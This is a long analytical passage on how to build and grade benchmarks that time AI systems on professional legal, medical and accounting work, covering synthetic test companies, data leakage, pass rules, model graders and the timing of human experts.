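Some benchmarks leave out confidential work, as OpenAI's GDPval does with tasks that need personal data or proprietary software. Redaction keeps more of it, but often removes facts that matter. Suppose a chart shows an operation on March 3, a fever on March 5 and a new antibiotic on March 8. According to Home Health Line's *What is protected health information subject to the HIPAA privacy rules?*, Safe Harbor requires the hospital to cut each date to the year. A doctor could then no longer tell whether the fever came two days or two months after surgery. Ages over 89 also become "90 or above". An expert might approve a less destructive method, such as moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, but someone has to pay for that review and accept the remaining risk. Law firms have no checklist for deciding when a contract is anonymous enough.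 Removing the unusual terms may protect the client, but those terms may be why the contract took three days to negotiate.

Using public records avoids much of the confidentiality problem. Court dockets contain real motions and evidence, and company filings contain real accounts. But they mostly show finished work, without the client's instructions, abandoned drafts or internal disagreements that led to it. The lawyer who handled a case may also be the wrong person to turn its public file into a task, because that lawyer is still bound by the duty of confidentiality in Rule 1.6. A model may also have seen the documents in training. One compromise is to add invented material to public records. AuditBench, a 2025 benchmark for checking financial statements, combined real statements from large American companies with synthetic transactions.

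With consent, a test builder can use complete files. But a company's books also contain information about employees, customers and suppliers, who may have their own rights to privacy or confidentiality. Companies that agree are also unlikely to be typical, since a firm with disorderly accounts or a pending lawsuit has good reason to refuse. A suite that depends on consent may therefore cover very few organisations. AccountingBench, which the company Penrose published in 2025, tested whether AI agents could close the books of just one real software business.

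The most realistic option is for a firm or hospital to run the test itself and release only the scores. Employees who have never worked on the client can serve as low-context workers. This arrangement can still raise legal questions. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), colleagues at the same US firm may share a client's tax information without consent if it stays in the country. That exception is for preparing the client's return, so a test of an AI system would probably need consent or another exception. Even statistical compilations of return information require consent, with some exceptions, according to The Tax Adviser, so a firm might need legal review before releasing a table of how long different kinds of return take.

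On-site tests are also hard to compare. If one hospital's model succeeds on 60% of tasks and another's on 40%, the difference could come from the models, the patients or the graders, and outsiders can't inspect the cases to find out which. These tests are better for checking whether results from a shared suite hold up in practice than for replacing the suite.

### How Mercor built its accounting companies

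*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) has the best-documented synthetic worlds for accounting. Mercor built it with Ramp, a financial software company, and 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience. The main test has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Each company is frozen at month-end, when accountants "close" the books by checking that every transaction is in the right place. Each company has its own accounting system, past balances and way of earning money, and its tasks draw on about 73 different files on average.

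The designers first gave each company a broad profile, so that the companies would vary in size, industry and location. They then wrote a specification describing every file and task, and listed every contradiction they planned to plant. For each company, they revised one sample document until its style and formatting looked realistic, then used it to write a style guide. They checked the other files against both the guide and the specification. Software generated most of the files, but experts specified and reviewed them. The team also compared the documents with public sources to check that no model could have memorised them.

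One planted error, for example, is in the accounts of an 11th company, a small law firm. The task is to check money the firm has spent on behalf of clients and expects to get back. The firm should record this spending as an asset, but its accounts list $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense. An addendum elsewhere in the files determines the correct treatment. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found the bills but never opened the addendum, and reported that the accounts needed no correction. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria.

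Invented companies also make it easier to time people fairly. No accountant has worked for the client before, so everyone except the people who built or reviewed the files is a low-context worker.

The checks were fairly thorough. Software scanned each company's files for accidental contradictions, several experts reviewed them for realism, and three to five experts tried some of the tasks. Finally, accountants who had never seen the material solved 20 tasks. Their answers differed from the official solution on one task, and on only three of 276 grading criteria. This suggests that most tasks are solvable and have one defensible answer, although with a sample of 20, the true rate of faulty tasks could plausibly be as high as about 25%. In a larger check for *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen and colleagues had independent experts redo 96 tasks and found minor problems in 10% of them.

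Neither check establishes that the tasks resemble ordinary work, since an accountant can solve a problem that would never come up in a real company. Selection also made the accounting set less representative, because Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the companies on which three leading models scored lowest. They had already removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for missing information, which they acknowledge excludes a skill that accountants use constantly.

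This selection is reasonable for a leaderboard, which needs room for models to improve, but it would bias a time horizon downwards, so a timed suite should keep the tasks that models already do well. A suite of tasks that are easy for models relative to the time they take people has the opposite bias.

### Keeping the answers out of training data

After solving the confidentiality problem, a suite builder must decide whether to keep the tasks secret. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 tasks in *APEX-Agents*, with the files, grading criteria and reference answers, so anyone can look for mistakes or rerun the test. But developers can also train on the material, deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web, and a later model might then score well because it was trained on the answers.

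For *APEX-Accounting*, Mercor released ten tasks from the invented law firm and kept the main 160 as a held-out set, meaning tasks that the builder never publishes. Outsiders can judge the style of the tasks from the public sample, but they have to trust Mercor that the rest are sound. The sample also isn't typical, because the law firm was the easiest of the 11 companies that qualified.

Comparing scores on public and private tasks can help detect leakage, but only with a baseline. The public tasks are easier, so a higher score on them is not by itself a sign of leakage. Claude Fable 5, for example, met 67.9% of the criteria on the public tasks and 56.4% on the private ones. Across the nine models that Benchek and colleagues tested, the gap ranged from slightly below zero to almost 14 percentage points. If later models showed much larger gaps, leakage would be a plausible explanation. With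 only ten public tasks, however, the comparison can detect only a large change.

Private tasks can also leak during testing, because the company running the model receives each prompt and file. METR therefore requires zero data retention (the provider doesn't store inputs or outputs after processing them) for its private tasks, and looks for a host that offers this when it tests open-source models. The same condition would help a law firm that tests AI on real files, since the privacy policy in *Heppner* allowed Anthropic to keep users' data and train on it. METR still has to trust the provider to comply, and zero retention doesn't by itself give a firm permission to share a client's information.

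A sensible compromise would be to publish a representative sample of the tasks, let independent experts inspect the private ones under a confidentiality agreement, and replace some tasks regularly. Synthetic worlds make replacement easier because designers can create a new fictional company from a similar specification. They would still have to time people on the new tasks, since a small change in the files can make a task take much longer.

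### Are invented files easier than real ones?

Invented files probably make tasks easier. Their designers make sure that everything necessary is there, while a real company may have thousands of irrelevant documents and no record of the one decision that matters. Real files can also contain mistakes that nobody planned or noticed. METR's finding that agents do worse on messier software tasks is consistent with this, but those tasks differed in more than the condition of their files.

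Synthetic tasks can be harder than real work. A designer may plant more traps in one month's accounts than a typical company would produce in a year. A real accountant can often resolve a confusing invoice by asking a colleague, whereas an agent has only the files. Redaction can also make tasks harder if it removes a date or relationship that would have made the answer obvious.

The effect of these changes on a time horizon depends on how much they alter the task's difficulty for people relative to AI systems. Suppose a real month-end close takes a person five hours, including two spent sorting through irrelevant invoices that a model can skim in minutes. Removing the invoices cuts the human time to three hours but barely changes the model's chance of success. A success then counts as completing a three-hour task instead of a five-hour one, so the cleaned suite would understate the model's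 horizon. If the invoices had confused the model much more than the person, removing them would overstate it.

A direct test would compare how similar people and the same models perform on a real set of files and on an invented version of it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for law, medicine, accounting or sales. A company could run one internally by having experts build a fictional version of one month's accounts, then giving each version to half of a group of accountants. It would only need to release the completion times and success rates, with whatever consent those require. Even 20 or 30 pairs of real and invented files would give suite builders a first estimate of how far, and in which direction, to adjust results from invented companies.

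## How can work be graded when there is no single right answer?

Calculating a time horizon requires marking each attempt as a pass or fail, but graders can't test a legal memo or a care plan by running it, as they can with code. They can instead award points against a list of criteria, require the work to meet every criterion, compare it with a professional's version, or ask whether a manager would accept it unedited. The same draft can pass under one of these rules and fail under another, and experts who apply the same rule often disagree. A success rate for professional work is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the pass rule and some measure of how reliably graders apply it.

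### Four pass rules and one lease

In the earlier example of the dentist's office lease, a lawyer checks the lease against the emailed terms, then returns a marked-up copy and a one-page note. This work can be graded with a rubric, a list of separate criteria written by experts. The table shows an invented rubric for the task and how two drafts do on it.

| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
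| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects the rent to the agreed figure | 15 | Met | Met |
| Makes the landlord pay for structural repairs, as agreed | 20 | Met | Met |
| Adds the agreed option to renew | 15 | Met | Met |
| Caps the dentist's personal guarantee at one year's rent | 10 | Met | Met |
| Adds a right to install plumbing and X-ray equipment | 10 | Met | Met |
| Flags the landlord's right to move the dentist to another unit | 10 | Missed | Met |
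| Leaves clauses that match the emails unchanged | 5 | Met | Met |
| Ranks the points to negotiate by importance | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains them in terms a dentist can follow | 5 | Met | Met |
| Keeps the note to one page | 5 | Met | Missed |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 95 |

With partial credit and a pass mark of 80, both drafts pass. Under this rule, a draft can pass despite small faults, but tidy presentation can also make up for a missed clause. The pass mark is also a judgment call, since only Draft B would pass at 92.

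Under all-pass scoring, which counts a task as done only if every criterion is met, both drafts fail. This suits a tax return, where one wrong figure can spoil the whole return, but here a few extra lines in the note fail a draft just as the missed clause does. All-pass scoring also gets stricter as rubrics get longer. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the rest, it passes a ten-criterion rubric 60% of the time and a 40-criterion rubric 13% of the time. Longer tasks usually have longer rubrics, so the scoring could explain some of the drop in success on longer tasks.

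In a pairwise comparison, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work for the same task, so each piece's result depends on what it is compared with. If the professional's version caught the relocation clause but left out the option to renew, a grader might well prefer Draft A, but Draft A would lose to a more careful professional's version. Two equally good lawyers would each win about half of their comparisons, so a model with a 50% win rate matches the professional, and a model needs to be clearly better to win 80%.

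A manager who must either accept the work unedited or reject it would send out Draft B but probably reject Draft A, because a dentist can't easily move plumbed-in equipment to another unit. This rule comes closest to what an employer wants to know, and the "employee standard" that none of Hong's six models met is similar. The rule is also the hardest to reproduce, because managers differ in what they will accept.

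Test builders haven't settled on one rule. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses all-pass scoring for a test of reasoning about professional documents and Elo ratings, a ranking system borrowed from chess, for a test of knowledge work. Builders also have to decide what to grade. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, separates choosing which result to inspect from choosing which properties to judge and how. For the lease, a grader who looked only at the marked-up copy would find no faults in Draft B.

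### GDPval: comparison with a professional's work

The best-known test based on pairwise comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, up to five per sector. The list includes lawyers, accountants, nurses and several sales jobs, but no physicians.

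The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They based the tasks on work they had produced on the job. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the writer's finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI's models screened the submissions for errors, and then people reviewed each task at least three times and five times on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the files provided. Another expert then worked with the writer on any remaining problems.

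Experts graded models on a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. They saw the request, the files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. Each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says experts could rate a model's work as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model had nine comparisons per task. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's responses sometimes mentioned xAI's Grok by name.

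The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 but gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Anyone quoting a score should say whether ties count as passes, because the public leaderboard reports wins alone and wins plus ties separately, as Epoch AI notes. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* runs the 220 public tasks independently, but it reports Elo ratings from comparisons between pieces of work. These ratings rank models but don't show how often a model's work would satisfy an employer.

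Work that loses to a professional's may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave new experts the cases that GPT-5 had lost and asked how bad its work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In nearly half, the work was acceptable but weaker. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If the other 61% of comparisons were all losses, and only work rated bad or catastrophic had counted as a failure, its success rate would have been about 82%. This is a rough calculation, partly because new experts might also have disagreed with some of the wins, but it shows how much the success rate depends on the grading rule.

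The 23% also shows how often experts differ. Across the public tasks, inter-rater agreement (how often two graders reach the same verdict on the same work) was 71%, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. If models and professionals won equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

OpenAI also trained an AI model to grade in place of a human expert. This model grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% for a second expert. Since chance agreement is 50%, the model grader got only about three-quarters as far above chance as a second expert did. Agreement, both among experts and between the model grader and experts, was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Pairwise grading therefore becomes less reliable as models approach the professionals' level.

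Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Thirty tasks are few for a whole occupation, and the public scores use only five tasks per occupation. All the tasks are self-contained computer work that a model attempts once, without talking to a client or revising a draft. The requests are also unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files.

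Experts who compare finished documents also respond to appearance. GPT-5 lost comparisons mostly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Telling it to check the layout and correctness of its files eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client would care about formatting too, but the higher win rate is little evidence that GPT-5 had become better at law or accounting.

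### How experts write rubrics, and what goes wrong

Rubrics replace one broad judgment with many narrow ones. An expert typically works through the task or studies a good solution, lists what a competent answer must contain, and splits the list into statements that another person can mark as met or not met.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the largest example written by physicians. Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a message about sudden chest pain, for instance, a physician might award 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and deduct 8 for advising them to wait until morning. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. Without negative points, an answer that met every positive criterion would get full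 marks even if it also recommended a dangerous dose. HealthBench has no pass mark, so anyone using it to measure a time horizon would have to choose one.

The physicians agreed with each other about whether an answer met a criterion only roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of criterion. The model grader, GPT-4.1, matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes. But *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI validated the grader criterion by criterion only on 34 criteria that many conversations share. It is much less clear how well the grader applies the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

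Poeltl and colleagues tried a different design in MBABench-2.0, their benchmark of 101 tasks in which agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. All the tasks share one rubric of 129 criteria, of which 105 to 126 apply to any given task. The researchers could therefore test their grader on every criterion it applies. A shared rubric works here because good financial spreadsheets have a lot in common, such as clear units and a single place for assumptions. A memo on child custody and a memo on a merger share much less, so legal and medical suites will probably still need separate criteria for each task.

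Both designs can fail in similar ways. The most dangerous problem is a missing criterion, because the score does not reveal it. If the lease rubric had also omitted the relocation clause, Draft A would have received full marks. A good way to find such gaps is to have a second expert do the task before seeing the rubric.

Criteria that an agent can meet with little or no work inflate scores. In MBABench-2.0, an agent that returned the input file unchanged would generally score around 50%, because that file already has labelled assumptions and sensible formatting. Poeltl and colleagues identified nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping or repeating what it was given, and cut their weight to 35% of the normal value. Any suite builder can check for this problem by grading an empty or untouched file.

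Weighting can also hide failure. Correct final calculations count for at most 10.4% of the MBABench-2.0 score, so a workbook with wrong answers can still get about 90 out of 100. Claude Code running Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 at its highest reasoning setting, but no agent passed more than 16% of tasks under the benchmark's pass rule, which requires correct final answers and allows only a few other violations. Poeltl and colleagues warn that the average score can be deceptively high even for an unusable spreadsheet.

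Finally, a good answer can lose points because the rubric's author didn't foresee it. A lawyer who persuaded the landlord to accept a larger deposit and no personal guarantee would fail the criterion about capping the guarantee, though the dentist might be better off. MBABench-2.0 avoids some of these cases by giving every agent a set of "house standards", like those of a real firm, that settle matters such as whether costs appear as negative numbers. The agents never see the rubric. House standards work well for conventions, but they can't cover every reasonable way to negotiate a lease.

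### Can a model do the grading?

MBABench-2.0 also provides some of the best 2026 evidence on model graders. Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, and an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol judges the other 109. To test this grader, experts marked 12 real attempts by hand, which gave 1,152 verdicts. The grader matched the experts on 96.4% of them. It missed 11.1% of the violations that experts found and wrongly reported violations in 1.82% of cases where the criterion was met.

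The 96.4% is less impressive than it looks. These error rates imply that the agents violated only about a fifth of the criteria, so a grader that approved everything would have been right about 81% of the time. The 96.4% also can't be compared directly with GDPval's 66%, because judging whether a row has a clear label is easier than judging which of two reports is better.

With so many criteria, even a small rate of false alarms makes it unworkable to require a pass on every one. If the false alarms were independent, a perfect workbook would pass all 109 judged criteria only about 14% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow between one and three violations at each of four levels of importance, which raises a perfect workbook's chance of passing to 94.6%. But this tolerance and the missed violations let some faulty work pass, so the researchers describe their pass rates as upper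 bounds.

The same grader missed 3.4% of errors when experts planted one clear error at a time in otherwise good workbooks, less than a third of its miss rate on real attempts. Real mistakes are probably less clear-cut than planted ones. A builder who validates a model grader only on planted errors will overestimate its accuracy.

Researchers also worry that models favour work in their own style when grading. GDPval gives some reason for this worry, since its GPT-5-based grader agreed less well with experts on the work of strong OpenAI models than on the work of others. To check for this bias in MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues regraded 303 attempts with Fable 5.1, a model from a different company. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 11.3 points under the GPT-based grader and by 11.6 under Fable, so neither grader seems to have favoured its own family. Narrow criteria may leave less room for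 taste than an overall preference does, but one comparison in one kind of work isn't enough to establish that.

Changing the grader can still change the scores. Fable marked attempts 1.9 points lower on average. A builder who switches to a better grader every year should regrade a sample of old attempts each time, because some of the apparent change in the models will come from the grader. Model graders also can't reliably grade every task. OpenAI excluded 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks from automated grading because, for example, its grader had no internet access and handled audio poorly. OpenAI doesn't use the grader to replace experts.

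### Tests scored by code

Some builders avoid the problem by choosing only work that a program can check. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a benchmark of 1,490 task instances from 55 fields of digital work, based on projects that experts had already completed. It scores most tasks with code that compares the agent's files with the expert's reference files. Depending on the task, the code might compare figures within a tolerance, measure the distance between two 3D shapes or check how a program responds to fixed inputs.

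The most common pattern is "gate-and-score". The work must first meet a basic condition, such as the file opening without errors, or it gets zero. Code then scores its quality from 0 to 1. Reviewers send a task back if its only proposed check is to ask a model whether the result looks right. A minority of tasks, mostly involving images or video, do use a model, but it answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers.

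The gap between partial credit and a full pass is large here too. On the easiest of the three tiers, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% but fully passed only 38.1% of tasks. On the hardest tier, it averaged 11.2% and fully passed none. These results date from mid-2026, and newer models have probably improved on them, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists the benchmark among that model's state-of-the-art results.

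Grading with code gives the same result every time and costs little, which makes it attractive for a suite that has to score thousands of attempts. But relying on it excludes tasks whose output code can't check. Sun and colleagues reject "design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because it has no checkable target, but accept reproducing an existing game, because code can compare the copy with the original. The second task is easier to grade because the original game's designer has already made the creative decisions.

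Scoring professional work only by code would miss similar things, such as whether a client should settle a lawsuit, whether a care plan suits a patient who lives alone and tends to skip appointments, and whether a letter explains an accountant's reconciliation well to a worried owner. Code can check the damages calculation in the lawsuit and the dose and follow-up date in the care plan, and the reconciliation itself is a good candidate for it too. If models are better at work that code can check, as METR's and OpenAI's findings on software suggest, a suite scored only by code would overstate their horizon for the profession as a whole.

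A sensible suite would use code to grade the parts that have one right answer, and experts or narrow rubric questions for the rest. MBABench-2.0 does this with its final calculations. One of its tasks requires a day-by-day model of a company over ten years and answers to 130 numerical questions. Only one agent, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, got all 130 right, which would have been enough to pass a test that checked only the numbers. It still failed the task because the company model it built had fixed dates and broke when key inputs changed.

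### What disagreement does to a success rate

Grading errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a system truly succeeds on a share p of tasks, and graders wrongly fail a share f of its good work and wrongly pass a share m of its bad work. Then:

measured success rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × m

GDPval's 71% agreement gives a rough idea of how large f and m might be. If the experts disagreed only because each made independent mistakes at the same rate, that rate would be about 18%, though the half-credit for ties makes this approximate. With f and m both at 18%, a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks appears to succeed on 76%, and one that succeeds on 10% appears to succeed on 24%, while a true rate of 50% is unchanged. Such errors flatten the success-duration curve, which hardly affects the 50% horizon but badly distorts the horizons at higher success rates.

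The table applies the formula to the hypothetical system described earlier, which has a true 50% horizon of two hours and a true 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Each horizon in the table is the task length at which the measured success rate falls to 50% or 80%.

| Grading | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| One grader, wrong 18% of the time | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
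| Majority of three such graders, wrong 9% of the time | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Lenient grader that passes 30% of bad work and fails 5% of good work | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

With a single grader, the measured success rate can't rise above 82% however good the system is, so a 90% horizon couldn't be measured. The lenient grader is a different problem because it also moves the 50% horizon. A model grader that misses more faults than it invents could have this effect, depending on the pass rule.

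The simplest remedy is to use several graders. As the table shows, three can halve the error rate if their mistakes are independent, but a borderline memo may confuse all three experts for the same reason. When graders split, a senior expert can read their reasons and make the final decision. This settles the grade and often exposes a badly worded criterion, but if the profession is truly divided, it replaces the disagreement with one person's standard. HealthBench addresses disagreement by publishing a separate version limited to its 34 shared criteria, each of which physicians had agreed was important. A suite built that way is more reliable but leaves out the contested judgments that clients often hire an expert to make.

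A builder who knows f and m can also reverse the formula to estimate the true success rate. With the lenient grader in the table, a measured rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 31%. The error rates have to come from a fairly large sample of whole attempts that experts have also passed or failed. The 12 expert-marked attempts in MBABench-2.0 are enough to study single criteria but too few to estimate how often the final pass or fail is wrong.

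Where real disagreement remains, the suite should report the success rate as a range. If three graders all pass 40 out of 100 attempts, all fail 35 and split on 25, the success rate is between 40% and 65%, depending on whether the disputed attempts count as failures or successes. Fitting the curve both ways would give a range for the horizon as well.

Graders should also mark the human baselines, mixed in with the AI attempts and unlabelled. A time horizon needs human attempts because the task times come from the people who pass. Poeltl and colleagues decided against a human baseline because the pass rate would depend on which modellers they hired, how long the modellers had and whether anyone reviewed their work first. That is reasonable for a benchmark that measures spreadsheets against a professional standard. If qualified people pass only 60% of the time under the chosen rule, a 50% success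 rate for an AI system is close to professional performance, and the rule may be too strict.

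## How are experts timed, and what does it cost?

The most reliable way to time a task is to pay qualified people to do it and record how long they take. This is cheap for tasks of an hour or less but expensive for tasks that take a week. A suite of 120 professional tasks, a fifth of them a week long, would need about 4,400 hours of successful expert work. Failed attempts, task-writing and grading could push the total above 11,000 hours. Many builders therefore ask experts to estimate the times instead, and some researchers have begun to use estimates from AI models. The few studies that compare experts' estimates with measured times suggest that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

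### Where the times come from

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, for METR's original software suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) analysed the 96 tasks in METR's updated suite that have measured times, excluding single-step tasks. Three-quarters of the 96 took people less than 1.3 hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours.

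Only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times, one fewer than in the original suite. One of METR's researchers has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimates for the other 26 could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

GDPval's task times are all estimates, made by the experts who wrote the tasks and checked by reviewers from the same occupation. The average is seven hours, and Tadepalli reports a maximum of 605 hours. The writers based the tasks on their own past work, so their estimates may be for someone who already knew the client, and would then be too low for a new hire.

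A third method is to have an AI model read an agent's transcript, the record of everything the agent did, and estimate how long a skilled person would have needed for the same task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. The method could cover thousands of real assignments at little cost. But an agent may do the task very differently from a person, and its transcript won't show what a person would have had to look up or think over. No published study seems to compare these estimates with the measured times of lawyers, doctors, accountants or salespeople.

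Models give fairly stable answers when asked how long a task would take a human. In *AgentTime* (2026), which studies how well agents predict their own running time, changing "a skilled human professional" to "a human expert" moved two models' predictions by about 3%. Both models predicted that people would take three to four times longer than the models themselves. For one huge task, both put the human time at 4,000 hours or slightly more, about two years of full-time work. That estimate could still be wrong, since the models may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

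### Checking estimates against the clock

One of the few direct checks for professional work comes from Vidgen and colleagues, who timed the independent experts who redid 96 tasks from *APEX-Agents*. The estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times 1.37, so the estimates were 24% too high. (The paper gives 33%, which matches a comparison with the average estimate for all 480 tasks.)

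Estimates for longer work were instead too low. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), finance professionals built ten large spreadsheet models, each forecasting or valuing a company. A former investment banker who helped design the benchmark had expected the models to take 12.5 hours on average, but they took 18.3, or 46% longer.

| Type of spreadsheet model | Estimated hours | Observed hours (two tasks each) |
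| --- | --- | --- |
| Full company forecast | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |
| Merger | 12–16 | 17 and 20 |
| Buyout funded by debt | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
| Valuation from future cash flows | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |
| Loan assessment | 10–12 | 6.5 and 7.5 |

Krumdick and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the estimator picturing an efficient worker using familiar methods. The people doing the work had only two to five years of experience and had to follow an unfamiliar rubric. The loan assessments were the exception because the professionals had already built the buyout models, which use much of the same logic. With that practice, the loan assessments took seven hours, but someone starting with one might have needed the full 10 to 12.

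Two other studies fit this pattern. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of how people use AI on small everyday tasks, took less time than they predicted on the easy versions. Tadepalli's analysis also covers an earlier METR study in which software developers forecast how long 246 repairs to their own projects would take. The median forecast was 1.5 hours and the median actual time was 1.2 hours, but the longest forecast was six hours and the longest actual time was ten. Tasks of more than four hours made up 9% of the forecast hours and 32% of the actual hours. Some developers were allowed to use AI, so the METR study is a weaker test of unaided human times.

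If people do tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, a suite built on estimates would make progress look slower than it is. Suppose a model's horizon appears to grow tenfold, from 1.5 to 15 hours. If the short estimate is off by as much as those in *APEX-Agents* and the long one by as much as those in *FrontierFinance*, the true growth would be from about 1.2 to 22 hours, or 18-fold. This combines two small studies with different estimators, so the size of the correction is very uncertain. But the possible bias is a good reason to avoid combining measured times for short tasks with estimates for long ones.

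### Choices that change the answer

Even with careful timing, the results depend on who does the work. METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its contractors. In law, a partner might finish a memo in half the time a second-year lawyer needs, at several times the hourly rate. A suite can use either as its standard, but a horizon based on junior staff will look longer and shouldn't be compared directly with one based on partners.

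Prior context matters far more than any of the estimation errors above, with a five- to 18-fold gap in times between METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code. Invented companies put everyone in the same position at first, but workers gain context as they go. Suppose an accountant spends two hours learning how a fictional company works and then completes ten tasks in an hour each. The time per task is one hour if the reading is left out, 1.2 hours if it is shared across the tasks, and about three hours if a different accountant starts fresh on each one. Three hours is the fairest comparison for an AI agent, which usually starts each task with no memory of the others. Measuring it means giving each person only one task per company, which takes far more people. A cheaper compromise is to vary the order of the tasks and record where each one fell in each worker's sequence, so that analysts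 can estimate the effect of practice.

Pay affects speed as well. According to Tadepalli, METR pays $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. One bonus rewards success, and another goes to whoever finishes the task fastest. METR describes the resulting times as closer to a lower bound on human time. A lawyer on a flat hourly rate, by contrast, has an incentive to keep polishing the work. The professionals in *FrontierFinance* were unpaid volunteers, so they had no financial reason to hurry or to take longer.

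Timing should exclude lunch breaks, but it is less clear how to treat time spent waiting for other people. If an accountant emails a client about a missing invoice and hears back two days later, counting the wait would turn a one-hour task into a two-day one without making it any harder. It is best to record both active and elapsed time, and to base the horizon on active time. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, already reports active operating time. Very long tasks are harder to time because people also think about them away from their desks.

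Builders also have to decide whether the experts may use AI. METR allowed web searches but no AI assistants on most of its tasks, though it allowed AI tools on RE-Bench. Banning AI keeps the human times comparable from year to year. But by late 2026 many professionals use AI every day, and some will be slower without it than they were before they adopted it.

How failed attempts are counted and which average is used can change a task's time estimate by a factor of two or more. Suppose three accountants pass a task after two, three and six hours, and a fourth gives up after ten.

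| Rule | Length of the task |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the two shortest successful times | 2.5 hours |
| Geometric mean of the successful times | 3.3 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successful times | 3.7 hours |
| Average that treats the failure as "more than ten hours" | 7 hours |

The last rule comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last when some observations stop early. In its simplest form, it assumes that a worker is equally likely to finish in any hour, so the average time is the total hours worked (21) divided by the number of successes (three). METR drops failures because its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It acknowledges that counting them would raise its time estimates, and that using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise them by about 25%. No rule is right for every purpose, but changing the rule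 between versions of a suite could shift the times enough to look like several months of AI progress.

Suite builders should publish these choices because they matter so much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, is a useful starting point. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers without a baseline should explain why and describe how they obtained expert judgments or another point of comparison. Builders of a timed suite should also report the pay scheme, the rule for failures and the type of average, and mark each task's time as measured or estimated.

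### OmegaUse-OfficeVal's protocol

Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published one of the most detailed timing protocols for office work. Their benchmark has 100 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations, of the kind a manager might give to an assistant or intern. They recruited 20 workers, interviewed them and had them complete sample tasks. Two randomly chosen workers then did each task without AI help. If the slower one took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster, a third worker also did the task.

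An expert checked each submission. If it fell short, the worker had to revise it until it passed, and the revision time counted towards the total. This suits professional work better than discarding failed submissions, because a manager who receives a poor memo usually sends it back. It also ensures that every task gets at least two usable times.

The pay scheme rewarded speed, but only for good work. Workers earned points on each task and lost them all if the expert sent the first version back. If neither worker had to revise and their times differed by more than 30%, the faster one got two points and the slower one got one. Otherwise each got 1.5. Each day, the top quarter of workers by points earned 1.5 times the base salary, and the next quarter earned 1.25 times. Since workers competed on speed only with others who did the same task, a long task did not put anyone at a disadvantage.

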